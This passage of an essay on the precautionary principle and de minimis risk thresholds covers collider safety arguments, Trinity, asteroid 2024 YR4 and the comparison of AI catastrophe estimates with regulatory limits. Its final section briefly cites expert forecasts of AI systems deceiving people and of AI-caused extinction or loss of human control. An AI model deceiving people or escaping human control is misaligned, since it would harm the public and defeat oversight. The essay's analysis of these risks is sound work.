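Precautions against earthly disasters have the same problem. A strong precautionary principle would require officials to ban a genetically modified crop that could conceivably spread and destroy an ecosystem. It would also require them to allow the crop, because a ban could conceivably cause a famine if a drought came that only this crop would have survived. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded that such a principle is paralysing because it forbids both regulating and not regulating.

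Sunstein's critics reply that most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the dangers of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. That is true of asbestos, but restricting the principle to severe dangers doesn't help with the crop, because famine and ecological collapse are both severe. To choose between them, officials have to consider how likely each is or how much evidence there is for it, and the catastrophe principle includes neither consideration.

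The *maximin* rule, which some philosophers use to make precaution precise, also needs a limit. Under this rule, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If officials count every conceivable outcome, the worst outcome of every option is probably human extinction, so they can't use maximin to choose between options. Stephen Gardiner, who defends a version of the rule, therefore counts only "realistic" outcomes. He also restricts the rule to cases where people cannot estimate probabilities reliably, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable.

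Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, report wide agreement that the principle needs a de minimis limit. They think it would be absurd to take precautions against a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion, the estimate for the orange dye that American courts banned.

### A minimum probability or a minimum of evidence

Officials could ignore dangers whose probability is below some figure, or dangers that lack scientific support. The bioethicist David Resnik prefers the second kind of limit. He would take reasonable measures against threats that are serious and "plausible", and he judges plausibility by asking, for example, whether a hypothesis fits what scientists already know, explains the observations and resembles earlier cases. UNESCO's version of the precautionary principle also applies to harm that is "scientifically plausible but uncertain",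 according to *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023).

Both limits are hard to apply to mobile phones. Their radio waves can warm tissue slightly but carry far too little energy to break the chemical bonds in DNA. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency still classed this radiation as possibly carcinogenic, partly because some studies had found more brain tumours among heavy users. A 2024 review commissioned by the organisation found no link between mobile phones and brain cancer.

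Suppose officials ignore lifetime risks below one in a million. About 0.6 per cent of Americans develop a cancer of the brain or nervous system, so a study of phones that could miss a 10 per cent increase in these cancers could miss an added risk of one in 1,700. Such studies cannot show that phones meet the limit, so officials would have to ask experts for their best judgement. If the experts thought there was a 1 per cent chance that phones cause cancer, and that the added risk would then be one in 2,000, the overall risk would be one in 200,000, five times the limit. If they thought the chance was only 0.1 per cent, the overall risk would be half the limit. Probably no one could defend one of these two estimates of the chance against the other.

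With a plausibility limit, the answer depends on what counts as support. Officials who insist on a known mechanism could have ignored the risk from phones all along, while those who accept suggestive studies of users would have considered precautions in 2011, such as advising people to use a headset, and would have less reason to after the 2024 review. Officials would still disagree about where to set the limit, but they would argue about physics and tumour studies instead of a guessed probability.

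The advantage of a plausibility limit is clearer for the untested solvent that damages DNA in a test tube, because nobody can estimate its risk. A probability limit gives no answer without a separate rule for such cases. American workplace law has one, which requires the regulator to prove the danger. Under a plausibility limit, the solvent qualifies for precautions straight away because DNA damage is a well-understood route to cancer.

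The political theorist Catriona McKinnon makes a similar argument about catastrophic climate change, which she considers scientifically plausible although nobody can give its probability. If governments take unnecessary precautions, they waste money that could have done good elsewhere, but if they fail to take necessary ones, the planet may become barely habitable. She thinks justice requires avoiding the second mistake because it would leave the worst-off people so much worse off.

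Plausibility alone, however, would justify precaution against too many dangers. The orange dye had caused cancer in laboratory animals, so the danger was plausible in Resnik's sense even though the estimated risk was tiny. Resnik himself notes that people may find a threat plausible yet think it almost certain not to happen. It would be sensible to take precautions when evidence makes a danger plausible, and to drop the danger once a reliable estimate puts its probability below a set limit.

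### Can the limit cancel the principle?

Precaution is for harms that nobody has yet shown to be likely, whereas under a de minimis rule officials ignore unlikely harms. An official who confuses a harm not yet shown to be likely with an unlikely one will ignore a solvent because no study has shown that it kills anyone. The limit would then prevent precaution in the cases for which people wanted it. Turner and Hartzell point out that requiring good evidence of harm before officials act has the same effect, because the precautionary principle then no longer applies when the science is uncertain.

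Aven and Seif's condition would prevent this, because it lets officials ignore a risk only if strong knowledge supports the low estimate. Carter and Peterson similarly think it would be ridiculous to call a substance's cancer risk de minimis if somebody puts it at one in a billion but is only 1 per cent sure of that figure.

They doubt, though, that anyone can combine the two numbers properly. Multiplying the estimated risk of one in a billion by the 1 per cent chance that the estimate is right gives one in 100 billion, so the less the experts trust their estimate, the safer the substance looks. This is backwards because the calculation leaves out the 99 per cent chance that the estimate is wrong. If the risk in that case is one in 10,000, the overall risk is also about one in 10,000, and the substance needs attention. The difficulty is that experts often can't say what the risk would be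 if their estimate were wrong.

Keeping the numbers separate has a different drawback. Suppose officials ignore a risk only if the estimate is below one in a million and the experts are at least 95 per cent sure of that estimate. They would ignore a risk estimated at 0.99 in a million with 96 per cent confidence, but not one estimated at one in a billion with 94 per cent confidence. Carter and Peterson think this is the wrong way round. Officials could usually avoid this problem by asking how sure the experts are that the risk is below one in a million. An estimate of one in a billion leaves more room for error, so the experts would normally be surer that the second risk is below the limit.

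The evidence needed to restrict an activity could depend on how bad the possible harm is. People might demand strong evidence if the activity could cause a rash, but accept much weaker evidence if it could wipe out a species. Carter and Peterson see the appeal of this but ask who decides how bad the harm is. An environmental agency may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon a disaster, while a construction company may not. If anybody's alarm is enough to lower the standard of evidence, almost every project will face restrictions. A legislature can settle this by deciding which harms count as grave, although the losing side may still disagree with its decision.

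The philosopher Daniel Steel sets the evidence requirement more systematically. He would first choose the harm to avoid, then pick the weakest requirement that keeps the principle from ruling out its own precautions. For the modified crop, requiring only that a harm be conceivable is too weak, because the principle would then rule out both the crop and the ban. Suppose scientists find that the crop's pollen kills important insects, while nobody has evidence that a ban would cause famine. If officials require a demonstrated mechanism, the principle supports a ban without also ruling it out. Steel would use that requirement and not wait for proof that an ecosystem will collapse.

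This keeps the limit as low as is useful, which is a good answer to the worry that it would cancel precaution. It works less well when the evidence on both sides is equally strong. If people in a poor region are already short of food and the crop would feed them, the ban also has a demonstrated way of causing serious harm. Officials would have to keep raising the limit until only one danger met it, and might end up waiting for proof.

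The economist Alan Randall pays more attention to what the precaution would involve. He would accept weaker evidence for measures that are likely to reveal more about the danger. A regulator could require better ventilation and animal tests for the solvent based on the test-tube result alone, then decide whether to ban it after the tests.

### Trading catastrophic risk for ordinary benefits

Even if officials know which risks to ignore, a cutoff can lead to contradictory decisions. Peterson (2006) argued that precaution is incoherent as a rule for choosing between options. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, strengthened the argument and extended it to rules with a fixed cutoff.

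Stefánsson begins with the modest assumption that a large enough ordinary benefit can make up for some small increase in the chance of catastrophe. Most defenders of precaution accept this because they don't want to forbid everything risky. He gives the example of artificial intelligence, which most people are happy for researchers to develop despite warnings of catastrophe, because it promises safer roads and better medical diagnoses.

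Peterson assumed that the benefit could exactly balance the risk. Steel objected that people who can only sort outcomes into rough classes, such as "good" and "excellent", cannot find an exact balance. Stefánsson assumes only that the benefit can be at least large enough to balance the risk. He does not need numerical probabilities either, as long as people can judge that some outcomes are more likely than others.

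Suppose officials overlook differences in catastrophic risk smaller than one in a million but insist on avoiding larger ones. A company offers them three pesticides. Each raises the chance of destroying the insects that pollinate crops by 0.4 in a million, and each improves harvests enough to make up for that. The officials therefore prefer one pesticide to none, two to one, and three to two. But all three raise the risk by 1.2 in a million, so the officials must also prefer none to three. Stefánsson proves that any rule of this kind can produce such circular preferences.

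A fixed cutoff avoids the circle. Officials could cap the total chance of catastrophe at one in a million and weigh ordinary costs and benefits below that level. If the chance without pesticides is close to zero, they would approve each pesticide on its own. But they would have to reject all three together, however much food the pesticides helped produce, because the combined risk is 1.2 in a million.

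This violates a principle that Stefánsson calls *sub-alternative dominance*, which says that if one plan is at least as good as another in every part, and the parts do not affect each other, it should be at least as good overall. The principle excludes parts that affect each other because a person may reasonably enjoy a few drinks on any one evening and still prefer not to drink every evening. The pesticides do not interact in this way, since each is as useful and as dangerous with the others as without them, yet the officials' verdict on the set contradicts their verdicts on its members.

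As with the preservative in the 500 towns, a regulator would have to foresee every future chemical to apply the cutoff safely. It could keep a running total instead, but it would then approve the first two pesticides and refuse the third only because the first two had used up the permitted risk, even if the third was far more useful.

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Steel, who defend precaution, have proposed always choosing the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considering other benefits only to break ties. In a later paper, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson applies this rule to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. Before its first run in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because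 nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that nobody could be completely certain. Under the proposed rule, CERN would have had to abandon the experiment, whatever its benefits.

Adding a de minimis cutoff would have let CERN go ahead. But if one more professor had sided with Rössler and moved the estimated risk from just below the cutoff to just above it, that tiny change would have made the experiment forbidden, however great its benefits. A vague cutoff avoids the sudden jump, but Stefánsson argues that it leads either to circular choices, as with the pesticides, or to cases in which every option is forbidden. He grants that the rule may still work better in practice than trying to calculate probabilities that nobody knows.

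Other critics question whether these results apply to precaution. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, objects that Peterson misstated the principle, partly by considering only the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Stefánsson replies that his version covers simple cases with one possible catastrophe, and that a general principle must give acceptable answers there too. His proofs do not cover complete ignorance, where nobody can say whether one outcome is more likely than another, but he thinks people are almost never that ignorant. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot measure on a common scale.

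Officials could avoid these contradictions by weighing every catastrophe by its probability, with no cutoff, but then even a very remote disaster could dominate their decisions if it were bad enough. They could also adopt the Rio version, to which Stefánsson's proofs don't apply if it only rules out scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay. As Turner and Hartzell observe, that version requires very little. A government could do nothing about the solvent and still comply if it gave some other reason.

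## How well a very small probability can be known

Officials need to know the probability of a remote catastrophe before they can weigh the danger by it or compare it with a cutoff, but they usually cannot measure it. Engineers cannot run a flight computer long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, and physicists cannot repeat an experiment a billion times to measure the risk that it will destroy the Earth. They have to estimate the probability from a scientific argument, which may contain a mistake.

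### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. A reader who wants the overall chance must also allow for the possibility that it isn't. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

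P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose the reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term of the sum is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the experts refined their calculation and got one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

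Ord and his co-authors think many arguments are more likely than this to be flawed. According to a statistical model they cite, journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Physicists who check a safety report for months probably do better. But in the example, they would have to cut the chance of a flaw to one in a million before it added no more to the total risk than the report's own figure does.

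A calculation can be wrong because of a mistake in the theory, in the model that applies it or in the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. TEPCO's first tsunami estimate for Fukushima was too low because it relied on a single modest wave.

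These possibilities matter much less when the estimate is high. If the report had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, the same doubts would have changed that estimate by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

### Strangelets and the surviving Moon

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York needed a safety argument of this kind in 1999, as it prepared to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collisions might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains a type of quark missing from ordinary nuclei. A negatively charged strangelet might attract nuclei and convert them into more of the same matter, growing until it had consumed the Earth.

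Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that a strange-matter disaster would require four unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny pieces of it (strangelets) would have to last, they would have to carry a negative charge, and the collider would have to produce one. The physicists also cited evidence from the Moon, where cosmic rays have caused some 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei over about five billion years, compared with the 200 billion gold collisions planned for RHIC. If a dangerous strangelet had ever come to rest there, the Moon would have turned into strange matter.

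The comparison isn't exact, because gold nuclei are much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon's rock so fast that it might break up. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few such explosions per galaxy in a thousand years. From this they calculated that RHIC had less than 2 chances in 100 million of rapidly destroying the Earth over its planned ten years. This bound could also fail, since a strangelet might decay before it reached a star and still last long enough to do harm at RHIC.

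The physicist Adrian Kent objected that neither team had considered how much was at stake. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he multiplied the bound of 2 in 100 million by the world's six billion people to get a maximum of 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The first version of the Brookhaven report described one of the bounds based on the Moon as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", though that bound was far weaker, at about 1 in 10,000, which allows up to 600,000 expected deaths.

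Kent later guessed how the physicists had come to write this. On their most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon could not have survived. Its survival therefore rules out certain disaster. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, cosmic rays should have made only about one dangerous strangelet there, with a 37 per cent chance of making none.

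After Kent's criticism, the Brookhaven team dropped the reassuring phrase, refined the weakest bound to about 1 in 100,000 and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They relied mainly on the theoretical arguments, which Kent did not examine. Kent also stressed that the bounds are upper limits, not estimates. The figure of 120 deaths is the most the astronomical evidence allows, and the true risk may well be zero.

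Kent thought a consistent policy would require a much lower bound. British rules for radioactive waste, as he read them, forbade a yearly risk above one in a million of an accident that would kill about five people. If an accident that would kill everyone must be proportionately rarer, the limit for such an accident is about one in 10^15 a year. Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test" instead, under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from large asteroids, about one in a billion a year. Kent did not see why the existence of a natural risk should justify adding an artificial one.

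In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found another gap in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own world intact even if such disasters were common in the universe. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year. By then RHIC had been running for five years. Kent's own paper mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds, and he corrected the error only in 2015, after a reader asked about the figure.

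### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN answered the warnings about black holes with two arguments in its safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008). First, physicists expect any microscopic black hole the collider made to evaporate almost at once. Second, cosmic rays would have made similar black holes, and if these lasted and could grow quickly, they would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

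A second argument helps most if a single error is unlikely to invalidate both. Kent warned that the astronomical bounds on strangelets also depend on theory, so one mistake about the physics could undermine both arguments.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who had analysed the risk of black holes from CERN's collider, once spoke of a probability below 10^-40. With a number that small, the total probability of disaster depends almost entirely on how likely the safety argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be if it were. Ord and colleagues suppose that the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed and that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the collider would stay within that limit only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, were below about 1 in 650.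 They thought nobody had justified a figure that low, and that CERN should not treat its report as the final word.

Their conclusion depends heavily on that last probability, and a flaw in a safety argument is not by itself evidence of danger. Jaffe and colleagues had made the same point about the loopholes in the Moon argument, which would remove a reassurance without making strangelets more likely. Even if CERN's argument failed, a disaster would still require a black hole to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly. Someone who gives each of these an independent 1 in 100 chance would put the chance of disaster, if the argument failed, at one in a million. After allowing for the 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, that amounts to 0.65 expected deaths. With a 1 in 10 chance for each, the figure is 650. It is hard to see what evidence would favour one of these guesses over the other.

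### The disputed figure from 1945

Before the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, for a 1959 magazine article. By Kent's account of the article, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of catastrophe was more than three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly less. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Kent's.

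Probably nobody calculated either number. The Los Alamos report on the question gives physical reasons why a chain reaction would not spread through the air, but no number for the probability. It mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way, and it recommends more work. In 2000 Kent put the question to Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos. Bethe suggested that Compton had made up the figure of three in a million "off the top of his head", and thought it "far, far too large".

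As far as Kent knew, Compton never corrected the article, so he may really have thought that a risk of this size was about the most he could accept in wartime. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

Bethe thought that the conditions for such a fire could not arise, and that it therefore made no sense to give it a probability. But the physicists of 1945 also had to ask how far to trust their own analysis. Nine years later, designers at the same laboratory overlooked an important reaction in the Castle Bravo test, which they knew to be dangerous. Their mistake is a reason for some doubt about the earlier calculation, but it doesn't justify Compton's figure.

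### An asteroid whose odds astronomers could measure

Astronomers had much better evidence about asteroid 2024 YR4, because they could watch it move. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, which is about 60 metres across and large enough to devastate a city, on 27 December 2024. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reports that three computer systems, in the United States and Europe, separately put the chance of an impact in December 2032 at about 0.05 per cent. Their results differed by less than a fifth.

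The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a UN-recommended collaboration of observers, issues a warning when an object more than about 10 metres wide has over a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. It issued one for the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 29 January 2025, when the chance was 1.3 per cent. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) said that the figure might rise to a couple of tens of per cent but would more likely fall back below 1 per cent. According to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025), it peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and had fallen to 0.004 per cent (1 in 26,000) five days later.

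Geometry explains why the figure rose at first. Suppose the asteroid could cross the Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the chance of a hit is 1.3 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 410,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

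The earlier figure could have been right even though it later fell. If 100 asteroids each have a 3 per cent chance of impact, astronomers should expect about 97 of them to miss.

Planetary scientists also have a published cutoff on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. An asteroid the size of 2024 YR4 drops to level 0, "no hazard", when its chance of an impact falls below 1 in 1,000. When NASA's estimate for 2024 YR4 reached 1 in 20,000, the scale's creator, Richard Binzel, told Space.com that this was "impact probability zero" (*'That's impact probability zero folks!' Earth safe from 'city-killer' asteroid 2024 YR4*). Astronomers kept watching, partly because the asteroid might still have hit the Moon. They put that chance at 4.3 per cent until new observations ruled it out in March 2026 (*Good news for the moon*).

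Errors were possible here as well. IAWN's *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (2025) notes that using several observatories kept astronomers from being misled by a bias at one of them, and that separate centres could compare results from different software. Suppose there was still a 1 in 1,000 chance that they had all made the same mistake, and a 1 per cent chance of an impact if they had. That would add one in 100,000 to the final figure, raising it from 1 in 26,000 to about 1 in 21,000, whereas the same kind of doubt multiplied the one-in-a-billion estimate by a thousand.

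### When the evidence cannot tell small numbers apart

Taking flawed arguments into account can leave a person with a probability that rests on little more than a guess. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck argues in *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* that it can then be reasonable to treat the probability as zero. She wrote it for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors.

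Clatterbuck compares evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres. The ruler can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but not whether it is 10.4 or 10.6. Similarly, a weather forecaster may be able to tell a 10 per cent chance of rain from a 30 per cent chance, but not 11 per cent from 12. If people can't tell from the evidence whether a probability is one in a billion or zero, she thinks they need not base a decision on the difference.

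This differs from ignoring probabilities just because they are small. The chance of 40 heads in a row from a fair coin is about one in a trillion, and anybody can calculate it. Clatterbuck leaves open whether people may ignore known chances like this. Her argument applies to Pascal's mugging, where the probability only reflects the victim's uncertainty about what the world is like. Monton gives an example of how the calculation can fail. If one mugger promises a billion dollars for a wallet, a second may be waiting to offer two billion. Whether to hand the wallet to the first then depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can judge that.

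On this view the cutoff is less arbitrary, because it depends on how precise the evidence is. Astronomers may take a probability of 1 in 26,000 seriously for an asteroid they have observed hundreds of times, while someone with only a vague theory may be unable to distinguish that probability from zero. People still have to decide how poor the evidence must be before they treat a small probability as zero.

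Clatterbuck doesn't always recommend rounding down. Suppose an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a $10,000 missile has somewhere between no chance and a one in 900 million chance of stopping it. If saving the Earth is worth $100 trillion, the missile is worth buying at any chance above one in 10 billion. The evidence doesn't show whether the true chance is that high, but wasting $10,000 is a much smaller mistake than losing the Earth, so she would use a figure near the top of the range.

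Her answer changes if the missile could also do harm. For example, terrorists might steal it and use it to steer another asteroid towards the Earth. A buyer who counted only the chance of success would overrate the missile, but counting every possibility would mean balancing several tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate. Rounding them all down at least avoids favouring whichever possibility happened to come to mind.

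Clatterbuck's rule may be too permissive. She concedes in a note that people can nearly always find a model in which a disaster is impossible. If they are allowed to adopt any probability that fits their evidence, they can nearly always choose zero. A collider's operators could then dismiss the danger by citing the theory that is in doubt.

### Which way poor evidence should push an estimate

The formula averages the probability an argument gives and the probability a person would assign without it, weighted by how far the person trusts the argument. If the argument gives one in a billion, doubting it usually raises the overall probability above that, because almost any other figure would be higher.

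When an argument makes a danger look unusually large, doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. Suppose one small study suggests that a food additive kills 1 in 1,000 people who eat it, while experience with similar additives suggests 1 in a million. A toxicologist who gives the study only a 20 per cent chance of being sound should put the risk at about 1 in 5,000. Similarly, the mugger's victim should start from how often strangers with fantastic stories tell the truth, and the mugger's word gives him little reason to raise that estimate.

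Sometimes a person has no basis for estimating a very small probability. Ord and his co-authors consider the objection that, under their formula, nobody should even drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. This works for the pencil because nobody knows of any way it could cause such harm, but it doesn't work for a collider. Physicists could describe, step by step, how a strangelet might consume the Earth, and switching the machine off would avoid that danger without creating an obvious equal one.

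For an experiment like RHIC, then, physicists have a reason to be careful but no trustworthy estimate of the risk. Discussing the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that people often have to work with rough and contested probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. An experiment, however, can wait. Ord and his co-authors propose that one team estimate the risk and another try to prove the danger real, with each criticising the other's work. Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone built the machine, and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. He also thought Brookhaven could have lowered its bounds on the risk considerably with more theoretical research, perhaps combined with cautious preliminary experiments.

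## AI catastrophe estimates compared with the thresholds

As with a collider catastrophe, nobody can measure the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, but many AI researchers estimate it. They call the figure "p(doom)", which, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, may refer to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Most published estimates are well above the limits that regulators set for chemicals, aircraft and reactors.

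### What experts and forecasters estimate

In late 2025 researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists about 24 kinds of AI risk, including cyberattacks, fraud and the concentration of power. They used the Delphi method, in which the specialists answered anonymously over three rounds and could read one another's reasons and change their answers between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy.

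The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest estimate was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons. Weapons and cyberattacks came next at 21 per cent. With "pragmatic" precautions, both estimates fell to 12 per cent, and none of the 24 fell below 5 per cent.

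A computer failure that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as a catastrophe under the study's definition. At the British valuation of a prevented death, that sum is worth roughly 45,000 deaths, not a million. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened its account of the study with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", but Saeri and colleagues mention that some of the experts may have been thinking mainly of money. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. Readers cannot add the 24 figures together because, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out, the categories overlap.

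In March 2026, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting website, put the chance that humanity would be extinct or nearly so by 2100 at 5 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes about 3 of those 5 percentage points to AI. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent.

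A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The question did not specify a time frame. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent among the 1,321 researchers who answered this version of the question. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an answer of about 10 per cent when 241 AI models from 33 developers were asked the same question. Because these models learn from human writing, that figure may only reflect what people have already written on the subject.

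Individual estimates range from almost nothing to near certainty. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, told reporters that doom was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, puts the chance at 10 to 20 per cent, and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 per cent. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years at over 10 per cent, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported.

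Some estimates come with conditions that readers can easily overlook. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 per cent chance of extinction within three years, but only if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of about 50 per cent without naming a period. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

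### Estimates and thresholds in the same units

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent covers the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. Spread evenly, it comes to about 0.005 per cent a year, or 1 in 20,000. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, would allow a yearly extinction risk of no more than 1 in 100 million. The superforecasters' yearly figure is about 5,000 times that limit.

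The same method gives the other yearly figures below. Estimates without a date are spread over a century, and the aviation figure assumes a system that runs continuously all year. The last column converts each threshold into a total probability over the 74 years to 2100. A sceptic's estimate for that period is below the threshold only if it is lower than this figure.

| Estimate or threshold | What it counts | Yearly probability | Threshold as a total by 2100 |
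|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar | 1 in 21 | |
| Hubinger | Extinction | More than 1 in 95 | |
| AI models | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | 1 in 950 | |
| AI researchers in 2023, median | Extinction or lasting disempowerment | 1 in 2,000 | |
| Metaculus, the share due to AI | Extinction or near-extinction | 1 in 2,500 | |
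| *American reactor target* | Serious damage to one reactor's fuel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 135 |
| *British upper limit for the public* | One person's death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 135 |
| Superforecasters in 2022 | Extinction | 1 in 20,000 | |
| *American workplace benchmark* | One worker's death | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 610 |
| *Aviation limit* | One kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 1,500 |
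| *British "broadly acceptable" line* | One person's death | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 13,500 |
| *FDA limit for drug residues in meat* | One person's cancer | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 950,000 |
| *Russell's limit* | Extinction | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1.35 million |
| *Kent's limit for an accident that kills everyone* | Extinction | 1 in 10^15 | 1 in 13.5 trillion |

An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction by 2100 is below the reactor target, the British upper limit and the workplace benchmark, but above the aviation limit and every stricter threshold.

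The rows do not all measure the same kind of harm. Extinction kills everyone alive, so a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 20,000 gives each person at least that risk of dying. As an individual risk, this falls within the band that British regulators call tolerable for the public, but it also means about 400,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people. Taken literally, the British limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people would also permit this extinction risk. Regulators wrote that limit for industrial sites and presumably never considered an accident that could kill everyone.

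Averaging a risk over many years can also understate it for the years in which it is concentrated. If the whole 0.38 per cent fell in the decade when companies first built very powerful systems, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 2,600.

People might accept a risk above a de minimis threshold for new medicines or faster economic growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate for the extra growth that AI might bring.

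### Where Russell's figure comes from

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), Russell argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Koch, a columnist, reports that Russell used one in a million for the meltdown and compared the extinction limit to the risk from asteroids.

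The American target for core damage is one in 10,000 a year, which differs from both meltdown figures. If that target were made 10 to 100 times stricter, as Russell does with his own figure, the limit for extinction would be between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. The superforecasters' estimate would also exceed that limit, but by a factor of 5 to 50 instead of 5,000.

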